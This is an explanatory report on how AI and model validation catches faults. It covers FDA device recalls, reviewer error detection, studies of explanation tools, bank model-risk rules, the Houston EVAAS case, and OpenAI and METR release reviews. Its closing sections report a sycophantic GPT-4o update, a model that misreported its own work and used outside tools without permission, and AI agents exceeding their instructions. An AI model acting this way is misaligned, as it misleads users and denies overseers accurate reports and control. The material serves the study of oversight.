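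Some of the other 1,354 devices may still have been properly validated, because not every product needs an outcome trial. For software that measures tumour volume, a comparison with careful manual measurements at several hospitals may be enough if doctors already know how to use the volume. But an alert meant to save lives by changing what doctors do needs an outcome trial.

Outcome trials for every device would be impractical. Researchers need about 6,700 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 5% to 4%. One such trial for each of the 1,357 devices would require about 18 million patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance, which would be enough to detect large effects or changes in common outcomes, but not a one-point fall in the death rate.

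Most of the trials that do exist are small. Nine of the 34 had fewer than 100 participants, and another 16 had between 100 and 500. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, and three of those did so by race or ethnicity. Companies ran 32 of the trials. Some trials excluded people on whom doctors might later use the device. For example, five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women.

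The study had no comparison group of devices without AI, so its figures can't show whether AI devices are tested less well than other equipment that comes through the same route.

### Do untested devices fail more often?

If a lack of validation leaves faults undetected, devices without clinical studies should have more problems once hospitals use them. Two teams have tested this by looking at recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product because of a problem.

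*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 events. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

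Recalls also tended to come early, with 43% of them in the first year after clearance. This is partly because many of the devices hadn't been on the market long enough for a late recall. But the pattern is similar after adjusting for time on the market, with about 3.4% of devices first recalled within a year and another 3.1% over the following two years. Testing before release would have had the best chance of catching these early faults.

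Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the same 903 devices as Windecker's team. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The table shows the raw recall rates, then the team's estimates for a typical radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems. Under the team's statistical model, each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true risk.

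| Clinical study in the FDA documents | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| Stated that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

Before adjustment, devices without a study were recalled three times as often as devices with one. After adjustment, most of the difference disappears and the ranges overlap almost completely. The team highlights a hazard ratio of 1.39 for devices whose documents didn't mention a study, meaning their rate of recall at any given time was 39% higher. But the range for that ratio runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes a ratio of 1, or no effect. The team counted a factor as raising the risk if the probability that it did so was at least 80%, which is a fairly low bar.

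Hardware had a much clearer effect. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device but only 2.1% of software-only products, and the adjusted hazard ratio was 4.45. A scanner recalled for a faulty part counts even if its AI works perfectly. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware, so their odds ratio of 2.8 may partly reflect its effect.

On the other hand, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because their model included problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor validation leads to these problems, and the problems lead to recalls, comparing only devices with similar problem reports removes part of the effect the team wanted to measure. Their method also shrinks weak effects towards zero to avoid false findings. The true effect could easily be larger than 39%, but 43 recalls are too few to show whether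 it is.

Recalls also depend on how many people use a device and how closely its maker monitors it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest these companies may have rushed products to market to please investors. But large companies also sell more units, and many employ staff to follow up complaints.

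The number of uses alone can greatly affect whether anyone notices a fault. Suppose two devices have the same fault, which shows up once in 10,000 uses. If hospitals use one device 1,000 times a year, the chance that anyone sees the fault that year is about 10%. If they use the other 100,000 times, somebody is almost certain to see it. The more heavily used device may be recalled while the other stays on the market.

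Even the count of recalled devices depends on the method. The two teams used nearly the same list at nearly the same time, but one found 60 recalled devices and the other found 43. Both also relied on FDA summaries for information about clinical studies, so a company that ran a good study but didn't report it there would count as having none. If careful companies are also better at paperwork, missing documents could be correlated with recalls without causing them.

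One of Ren's findings relates more directly to validation. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of usage problems, which include people using software in ways the manufacturer hadn't expected. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems can arise when hospitals use a device in a setting it wasn't designed for, which local validation might reveal. The evidence is thin, since some of the reports were manufacturers' own notices of corrective action, which may concern the same events as the recalls.

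A low recall rate isn't good evidence of validity either. More than nine in ten of the devices without a reported study had no recall, but somebody has to notice a fault before a manufacturer can recall the product. People notice when a scanner stops working or a program shows the wrong patient's image, while a model trained on biased labels keeps running normally, so nobody has a malfunction to report.

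## What people can detect when they read a model's outputs

People can find a fault that causes no malfunction only by comparing a model's outputs with independent knowledge of the cases. Before release, reviewers usually do this for a sample of outputs. Their review has its own error rate because it can miss faults.

### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a share *p* of the outputs that reviewers choose from is wrong, and a reviewer who reads a wrong output recognises it with probability *r*. Each output they read then exposes an error with probability *rp*. The chance that they read *n* outputs and notice nothing is (1 − *rp*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so:

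chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *rp*)<sup>*n*</sup>

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model marked 180 people as needing care and 820 as low risk. It was wrong about 20 of the 820, who needed care but lived too far from the clinic to visit. All 20 were in group B. Suppose reviewers check 30 patients against full records, which include information from outside the clinic. The table gives the chance that they miss the fault.

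| Where the 30 cases come from | Outputs to choose from | Wrong outputs | Missed if reviewers recognise every error | Missed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients marked as needing care | 180 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 20 | 55% | 74% |
| All patients marked low risk | 820 | 20 | 48% | 69% |
| Group B patients marked low risk | 180 | 20 | 3% | 18% |

Reviewers who check only the patients the model flagged will never find this fault, because everyone on that list does need care. If they sample from everyone marked low risk, they miss it almost half the time, even if they never make a mistake. Reviewers who overlook half of all errors but look in the right group do much better than perfect reviewers who sample from everyone. For a 95% chance of finding an error, perfect reviewers need 122 low-risk cases from the whole population but only 26 from group B.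 (The formula treats each draw as independent. If reviewers never draw the same patient twice, the 48% and 3% become 47% and 2%.)

Reviewers often don't know in advance which group to examine, but they can still improve their chances of finding the fault by dividing the sample between groups. With 15 low-risk cases from each group, perfect reviewers miss the fault 17% of the time. Dividing the sample too finely loses this advantage. If they took five cases from each of six groups, and only one group had the fault at the same rate, they would miss it 55% of the time. Maghool and Ceravolo point out that the choice of subgroups determines which differences anyone can see. In this example, a smaller share of group B was marked as needing care, which was a reason to look there.

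Reviewers also have to recognise that an error is part of a pattern. A sample of 30 low-risk cases from the whole population contains an average of 0.7 errors, and a reviewer who finds just one could reasonably dismiss it as an occasional slip. A sample of 30 from group B contains an average of 3.3 errors, all involving people who live far from the clinic. The chance of finding at least two errors is 17% in the general sample and 86% in the group B sample.

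All of this assumes that reviewers have information that could reveal the error. If they reread only the clinic's own files, *r* is zero for this fault, and they could read all 820 cases without finding it.

### What a clean sample proves

When reviewers check *n* cases and find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the model's error rate, at 95% confidence. This limit is the error rate *p* that would produce a sample with no errors only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

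If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 30, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, or 82 of the 820 low-risk patients. If reviewers recognise only a share *r* of errors, this upper limit rises to about 3/(*rn*), where *n* is the sample size. For reviewers who recognise half of the errors, the limit is about 20%.

The limit applies only to the population that reviewers sampled. Of 30 low-risk patients drawn from everyone, about seven will belong to group B. Even if reviewers find no errors in those seven cases, the error rate in that group could still be as high as around 35%, more than three times the true rate.

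### Interpretation bias

Reviewers can also misread correct outputs and test results. EDPS calls this interpretation bias and says it often comes from preconceptions or incomplete understanding. Its example is a diagnostic tool that gives each patient a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of a disease. Staff misinterpret the score if they think 0.8 means a patient definitely has the disease and 0.2 means a patient definitely doesn't. If the tool is well calibrated, 20 of every 100 patients who score 0.8 are healthy, and 20 of every 100 who score 0.2 are ill. A reviewer who makes this mistake could approve a procedure that sends those 20 ill patients home.

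EDPS also warns against selective reading of performance figures, which can hide unfairness and lead an organisation to deploy a biased system. A figure can mislead just because it lacks a comparison. For an experiment in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts who will pass the US bar exam, the test for qualifying as a lawyer. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

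*Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) links errors in AI development and use to human cognitive biases. These include anchoring, in which people start from a value they have seen and adjust it too little, and confirmation bias, in which they look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Both are a risk for a reviewer who sees the model's answer before forming an opinion, or who helped build the model.

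The EDPS suggests diverse teams, clear documentation, training and regular audits of how analysts interpret outputs. It also recommends explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of more than 100 peer-reviewed studies from 2018 to 2021 in which people made decisions with AI outputs and explanations.

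### Data scientists with explanation tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset on incomes in 1994, a trained model and an explanation tool. The tool was either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to draw as a separate graph for each input. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at 38.

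| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model of 1994 incomes may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| The average age replaced some people's real ages | 4 |
| Two inputs recorded the same information | 3 |
| The bands for working hours were arbitrary | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

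Participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems, even though the researchers asked a question about each one and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing it. They rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One participant wrote about the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The detection rate *r* ranged from 9% to 91% depending on the problem. These rates are rough because they come from 11 people, but they show why a single figure for reviewers' skill can mislead. A team could be excellent at noticing old data and still almost never notice duplicate categories.

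The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw these nonsensical explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Overall, only 18% rated it low on readiness and 14% were neutral. Few could say what the scores on the graphs meant. People with more machine-learning experience gave lower ratings. This fits the interviews with 23 data scientists in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), where novices used these tools out of curiosity, while experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution.

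Neither part of the 2020 study had a comparison group without explanation tools, so people might have done just as badly without them. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues then included such a group in a controlled experiment on 119 practitioners, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants worked with the data and model as usual, and others also had explanation tools. People with static explanations spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't help either and took more mental effort, although the researchers had expected them to encourage careful thought.

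The researchers' explanation is that people settle for an answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic, and an analyst has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Changing the age to 70 seems right because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it would not reverse the prediction because this passenger travelled first class. Increasing the family from three people to five would. A graph of the effect of age makes the wrong answer look well supported, and an analyst satisfied with that answer has no reason to test it.

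### When people can see the whole formula

SHAP and LIME only approximate how a complex model works, so a model simple enough for people to read in full might be easier to check. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with about 3,800 people recruited online. Most participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions.

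People who saw a formula with just two inputs were better at predicting the model's output but no better at deciding when to follow it. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still if they had always accepted its predictions.

The experiments also included apartments that the model priced badly, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the model's price by $700,000. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, but in three of the four experiments they corrected the model less on such apartments than people who didn't see it. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted them from the apartment itself.

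The fourth experiment supported this explanation. Some participants saw a message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates were further from the model's inflated price, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula did no harm. The researchers suggest that decision-makers record their own estimate first, but this experiment didn't compare people who did so with people who didn't. All four experiments used housing prices and members of the public, so the results may not hold for specialists.

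### Knowing what to look for

Reviewers may use explanations better if they have a particular fault in mind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training image models to use shortcuts. In one set of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to the pictures of children who had not reached puberty, so the model learnt to judge bone age from the tag.

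They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess models that identify dog breeds. Some of the models were sound and some relied on a shortcut. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions:

- SmoothGrad marks the parts of a picture that most affected the prediction.
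- TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the prediction.
- Influence functions find the training pictures that most affected the prediction.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
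|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV without a warning became less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but their median rating was neutral. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. The warning didn't help people who saw only predictions, and they still gave the faulty model a 4.

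Adebayo and colleagues' technical tests help to explain this. An explanation can highlight a hospital tag only if the picture contains one, so a reviewer has to choose pictures that do. Even then, methods that highlight parts of a picture sometimes marked the tag when a sound model was ignoring it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model uses it. Neither these methods nor TCAV reliably exposed a model that relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for one. *Feature salience* (2026), which used watermarks and changes in lightness, likewise concludes that explanations reflect how much a feature stands out rather than how useful it is for the task.

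*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some types of explanation may be effective at revealing unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score each type on this ability. But a reviewer may miss a fault even when the explanation contains enough information to reveal it, as the people who accepted the jump at age 38 did.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence in favour of explanations. In studies with 818 non-experts, the researchers compared ways of displaying how biased models decide on loans. People who understood a display better saw more bias in the model and trusted it less. The researchers then changed the displays to test cause and effect. Explicitly stating the effect of each input helped people detect bias, but the improvement was small (0.22 standard deviations). If the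 scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a random person with the explicit display would detect more bias than a random person with the other display about 56% of the time.

The same research shows how a supplier could mislead a buyer. Changing the display so that bias was less noticeable increased trust, even though the model was just as biased as before.

Correll and colleagues showed how extra information can have this effect. They asked 83 people, divided into three groups, to judge whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam, and gave them predictions from the model that predicts every Black man will fail. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a little background on the model. The second also saw the model's accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this, plus graphs of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information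 was accurate, but the researchers left out any measure of how much each input affected the prediction, which would have revealed the model's bias.

The people with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When they made a mistake, they were following the model 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Twelve of the 28 people with the least information raised concerns about race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. Nobody worked out the rule completely, and only three people came close.

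The 2025 and 2026 results probably differ because people were shown different information and asked different questions. Kaufman and colleagues displayed the influence of each input and asked directly whether the model used potentially discriminatory factors. Correll and colleagues' graphs were mostly about the candidates and showed almost nothing about the model's rule. Both results fit the view that explanations help when they contain evidence of the fault and reviewers know to look for it. In the bar exam case, a reviewer who suspected discrimination could have tested for it without an explanation tool, by changing the recorded race of one Black male candidate and running the model again, which would have turned a fail into a pass.

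### Practices that raise detection

Reviewers can record their own answer for each case before they see the model's, so that its answer can't influence theirs. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical help and the police for people in mental health crises. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice, but when a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when the system only flagged information instead of recommending a response. Comparing the system's recommendations with the clinicians' unaided decisions would have exposed its bias, but part of that bias would have been hidden if the clinicians had seen the recommendations first.

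Reviewers do best to label the whole sample before they see any outputs. In a pilot for the apartment study, people estimated one apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, and moved on to the next apartment. Those who saw the simple formula began to give first estimates closer to the predictions they hadn't seen yet, probably because they had learnt the formula. If reviewers alternate between labelling and checking, their labels could move closer to the model's outputs in the same way.

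An organisation can estimate *r*, the share of errors its reviewers catch, by secretly adding outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many they find. If they catch 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 48% to 85%. If the same reviewers found seven real errors, the sample probably contained about ten. This method works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Reporting the results by type of error also makes sense, given how widely detection varied among the 11 data scientists. Nobody can plant a type of error they haven't thought of, so a high detection rate doesn't show that reviewers would notice an unfamiliar fault.

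The same approach can test whether an explanation tool is worth buying. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers separately measure people's accuracy, confidence and time as they review cases with and without explanations. A tool that raises reviewers' confidence but not their accuracy only makes the review more persuasive.

**A second reader is most useful when they have different knowledge.** If two readers each recognise 70% of errors and work independently, together they will recognise 91%. With 30 low-risk patients from group B, the second reader reduces the chance of missing the fault from 9% to 4%. But one reader could check 60 different patients from the group with the same total work, and would miss the fault less than 1% of the time. When there are plenty of cases, it is better to read more of them than to read each one twice, unless the second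 reader can recognise errors that the first can't.

Two readers can also estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 8 of the first reader's 12, or two-thirds. If the second reader also found two-thirds of all errors, there are about 15. Together the readers found 14, so both missed about one. This estimate will be too low if both readers tend to miss the same errors.

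It helps to include domain experts among the reviewers. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a pattern is meaningful ultimately takes domain expertise. A radiologist, for example, knows that a hospital tag has nothing to do with the age of bones. But experts also need the right evidence about the model. In the bar exam experiment, a law student called the model unfair because law school rankings and test scores are imperfect guides to who will pass. The objection was sensible, but the model used neither.

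EDPS recommends teams that include stakeholders as well as data scientists and domain experts, although the experiments described here didn't test such teams. In the example of 1,000 patients, people in group B know how hard it is to reach the clinic and which of their neighbours have stopped trying. A reviewer who asked a few of them about the low-risk list would learn why its records are incomplete, and could then arrange for doctors to visit some of the patients on it.

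## Who does the checking, and who can stop a release

Even if doctors visit the clinic's distant patients and discover that the model has missed 20 people who need care, the clinic may still use the model. The doctors may work for the developer and play the problem down, the developer may refuse to show them how it chose the labels, or a manager may switch the model on despite their report.

A review can change a release only if the reviewers are independent and have access and authority. Independent reviewers didn't build the model and don't gain from approving it. Access means they can examine whatever could contain the fault, such as data, code or test results. Authority means they can delay or refuse the release, or take their findings to somebody who will.

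These properties multiply, so if any of them is zero, the review changes nothing. Suppose reviewers can examine half of the places where a fault could be, recognise 70% of the faults there, and report 90% of those they recognise, and managers act on half of the reports. The chance that a fault leads to a change is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 16%. Training the reviewers to recognise every fault they can examine would raise it only to 22.5%. Giving them full access would double it to 31.5%, as would having managers act on every report.

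### Effective challenge in banking

Banks used models to approve loans and estimate losses long before the AI boom, and US regulators wrote the best-known rules on who should check them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which it defines as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence.

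Bank regulators use incentives to make validation independent. The people who validate a model should generally not be those who developed it or use it, and should have no stake in the result. Banks can also tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The regulators didn't insist on completely separating validation from development, because developers may be the best people to run some tests, but someone independent then has to review that work critically.

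The regulators pointed out that users are less likely to question a model's result when it favours them, which is a good reason not to rely on users to challenge the model. A trading desk will complain about a model that overstates its risk, since this limits what it can trade, but has little reason to complain about one that understates it. If complaints from users are a bank's only check, it will tend to correct the errors that hurt users and keep those that benefit them.

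Competence includes knowing the business as well as the mathematics. Influence means that validators have explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to senior people. The regulators suggested judging influence by actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. Any organisation could similarly ask its reviewers to name the last release they stopped or altered. Reviewers who can't name one from the past several years either have no influence or work with exceptionally good developers.

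Under the 2011 guidance, if validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should not use that model until the deficiencies are fixed, except under very tight limits. It should reject a model that it can't repair. If the bank has too little data to validate a model before use, it should tell users and senior managers and add other controls.

A validation unit on its own doesn't guarantee any of this. In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model of how much one of its investment units could lose in a day. The old model had shown the unit exceeding its risk limit, and the new one roughly halved the figure. In a 2013 report, the bank described staff copying numbers between spreadsheets by hand, and a formula that divided by the sum of two rates instead of the intended average, which halved its result. The unit lost about $6 billion that year. Bad trades caused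 the losses, but the model had made the trades look safer. The reviewers had known about the manual process and asked the unit to automate it, but the unit never did and kept using the model.

### The status of SR 11-7 in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, under which people with enough expertise, independence and organisational standing should test the models. But the new text is looser in several ways.

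Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but a bank may use a model before validation for reasons such as an urgent business need, if it informs the people concerned and considers limits or closer monitoring. The 2011 text also allowed this, but gave a lack of data as its example of a reason. The regulators now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how a bank organises its risk staff. This is reasonable, since a separate department can do poor work, but it also lets a bank more easily defend a review by people close to the developers.

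Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies had already adopted this position on guidance in general in 2021, so the change is smaller than it looks. They expect the new text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance's largest gap is that it excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applicants but not a chatbot that tells them which loan to choose. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for the chatbot, and an opinion article in American Banker complains that this leaves them many of the hard questions. The agencies planned to ask banks how they use AI,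 including generative AI and AI agents.

### Access and the Houston teachers

The regulators don't list access to the model among the things effective challenge depends on, probably because a bank's validators work for the same company as the people who build its models. Access becomes a problem when an organisation buys a model. In the 2026 guidance, the regulators acknowledge that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but they still expect the bank to understand the product's design and performance and to compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

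The Houston Independent School District in Texas had no such understanding of EVAAS, the software it used to judge its teachers. EVAAS estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results by comparing those results with predictions based on earlier scores. The district used these "value-added" scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The vendor, SAS, treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not reveal them to the teachers or the district.

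Teachers and their union sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered whether the teachers had a fair chance to contest their scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information it gave them. A typing mistake in a pupil's record or a bug in the code could have made a score wrong, and nobody outside SAS could have detected the error or identified its cause.

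Even a proven mistake was hard to correct. The district had told teachers that recalculating one score would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and could change other teachers' scores.

The judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that the software had calculated their scores correctly, and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He rejected their other main claim, that using the scores was irrational. The district settled later in 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers over their value-added scores while those scores could not be verified.

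The court never found that the scores were wrong. The district was independent of SAS and had full authority to stop using the product, but without access to the algorithm, it had no findings to act on. The judge didn't order SAS to publish its code. In his view, if a public body's use of a secret algorithm denies people a fair procedure, the remedy is to end the policy and leave the trade secret intact.

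A buyer in this position could also negotiate for less than the full code. The district could have asked SAS to score invented classrooms for which the district already knew each teacher's contribution, or to rerun the analysis after correcting one pupil's record. Either test could have exposed a serious fault, though neither would have explained the method. The district needed to make the tests a condition of the contract, because a vendor has little reason to agree to them after the sale.

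### Two releases at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described a release in which its reviewers had ample access but too little authority. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

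OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had reviewed the update. Automated tests of ability and behaviour looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Experienced staff had also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

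OpenAI's published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test checked for it, which was a gap in verification. The testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The company had to weigh good figures against the testers' vague objection. It launched because users in the test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

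The good figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the model in the A/B test partly by the same kind of rating. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, flattery will raise the model's score in both training and the test, just as cost records misled both the training and the evaluation of the health software described earlier. The testers' impressions were the only evidence in OpenAI's account that pointed the other way, and the testers knew what the company wanted the model to be like.

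OpenAI could have delayed the release to find out what was wrong, though it would be unreasonable to stop every release because a tester feels uneasy. Suppose a harmful launch would be ten times as bad as a two-week delay to investigate. If the investigation would find any real fault, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance that the testers are right is above 10%. Several experienced people with the same worry could easily justify an estimate that high.

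OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the problems are hard to measure and A/B test results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes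 using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern | Some expert testers inside OpenAI | Researchers inside OpenAI |
| Evidence of a fault | Impressions, with no test for sycophancy | Poor results on alignment tests |
| Evidence for release | Good test results and user ratings | Greater ability on long tasks and writing |
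| Decision | Launched, then withdrawn within days | Not released |

The contrast suggests that safety staff had more influence in 2026, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept its promise about evidence that is hard to measure. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests, so nobody had to weigh a hunch against good test results. The circumstances were different too. The decision followed a summer of widely reported incidents in which AI agents from several companies had gone beyond their instructions, and a company under such scrutiny has more to lose from a bad launch.

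In both cases OpenAI was also judging its own product. Its reviewers could see far more than any outsider. Executives accepted the reviewers' findings in September, but they could have rejected them, and the public would probably not have known. The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

### An outside review with partial access

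In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review examined a claim by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developers did not intend). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not run their own tests or look through the company's records. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change.

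The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

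Even this limited access was useful. Someone who read only Anthropic's conclusion would expect it to hold for the next model, since the company would presumably keep its safeguards, but a reader of METR's reasons would expect it to hold only until the models became more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues could reach that judgement by examining an argument. Their skill could not help them find a fault that the internal report omitted, because, in the terms of the earlier calculation, they had no access to it.

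METR later got much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the risk that AI would speed up its own development. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders can't tell how much METR's work contributed to this.

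METR's greater access did not extend to the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help others speed up their development. METR could disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, so METR's independence matters more when more of the evidence is secret.

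Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the business they assess or depend on it financially. It has begun to give a METR team roughly the access that employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have moved into Anthropic's offices. Under the new terms, the company can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026).

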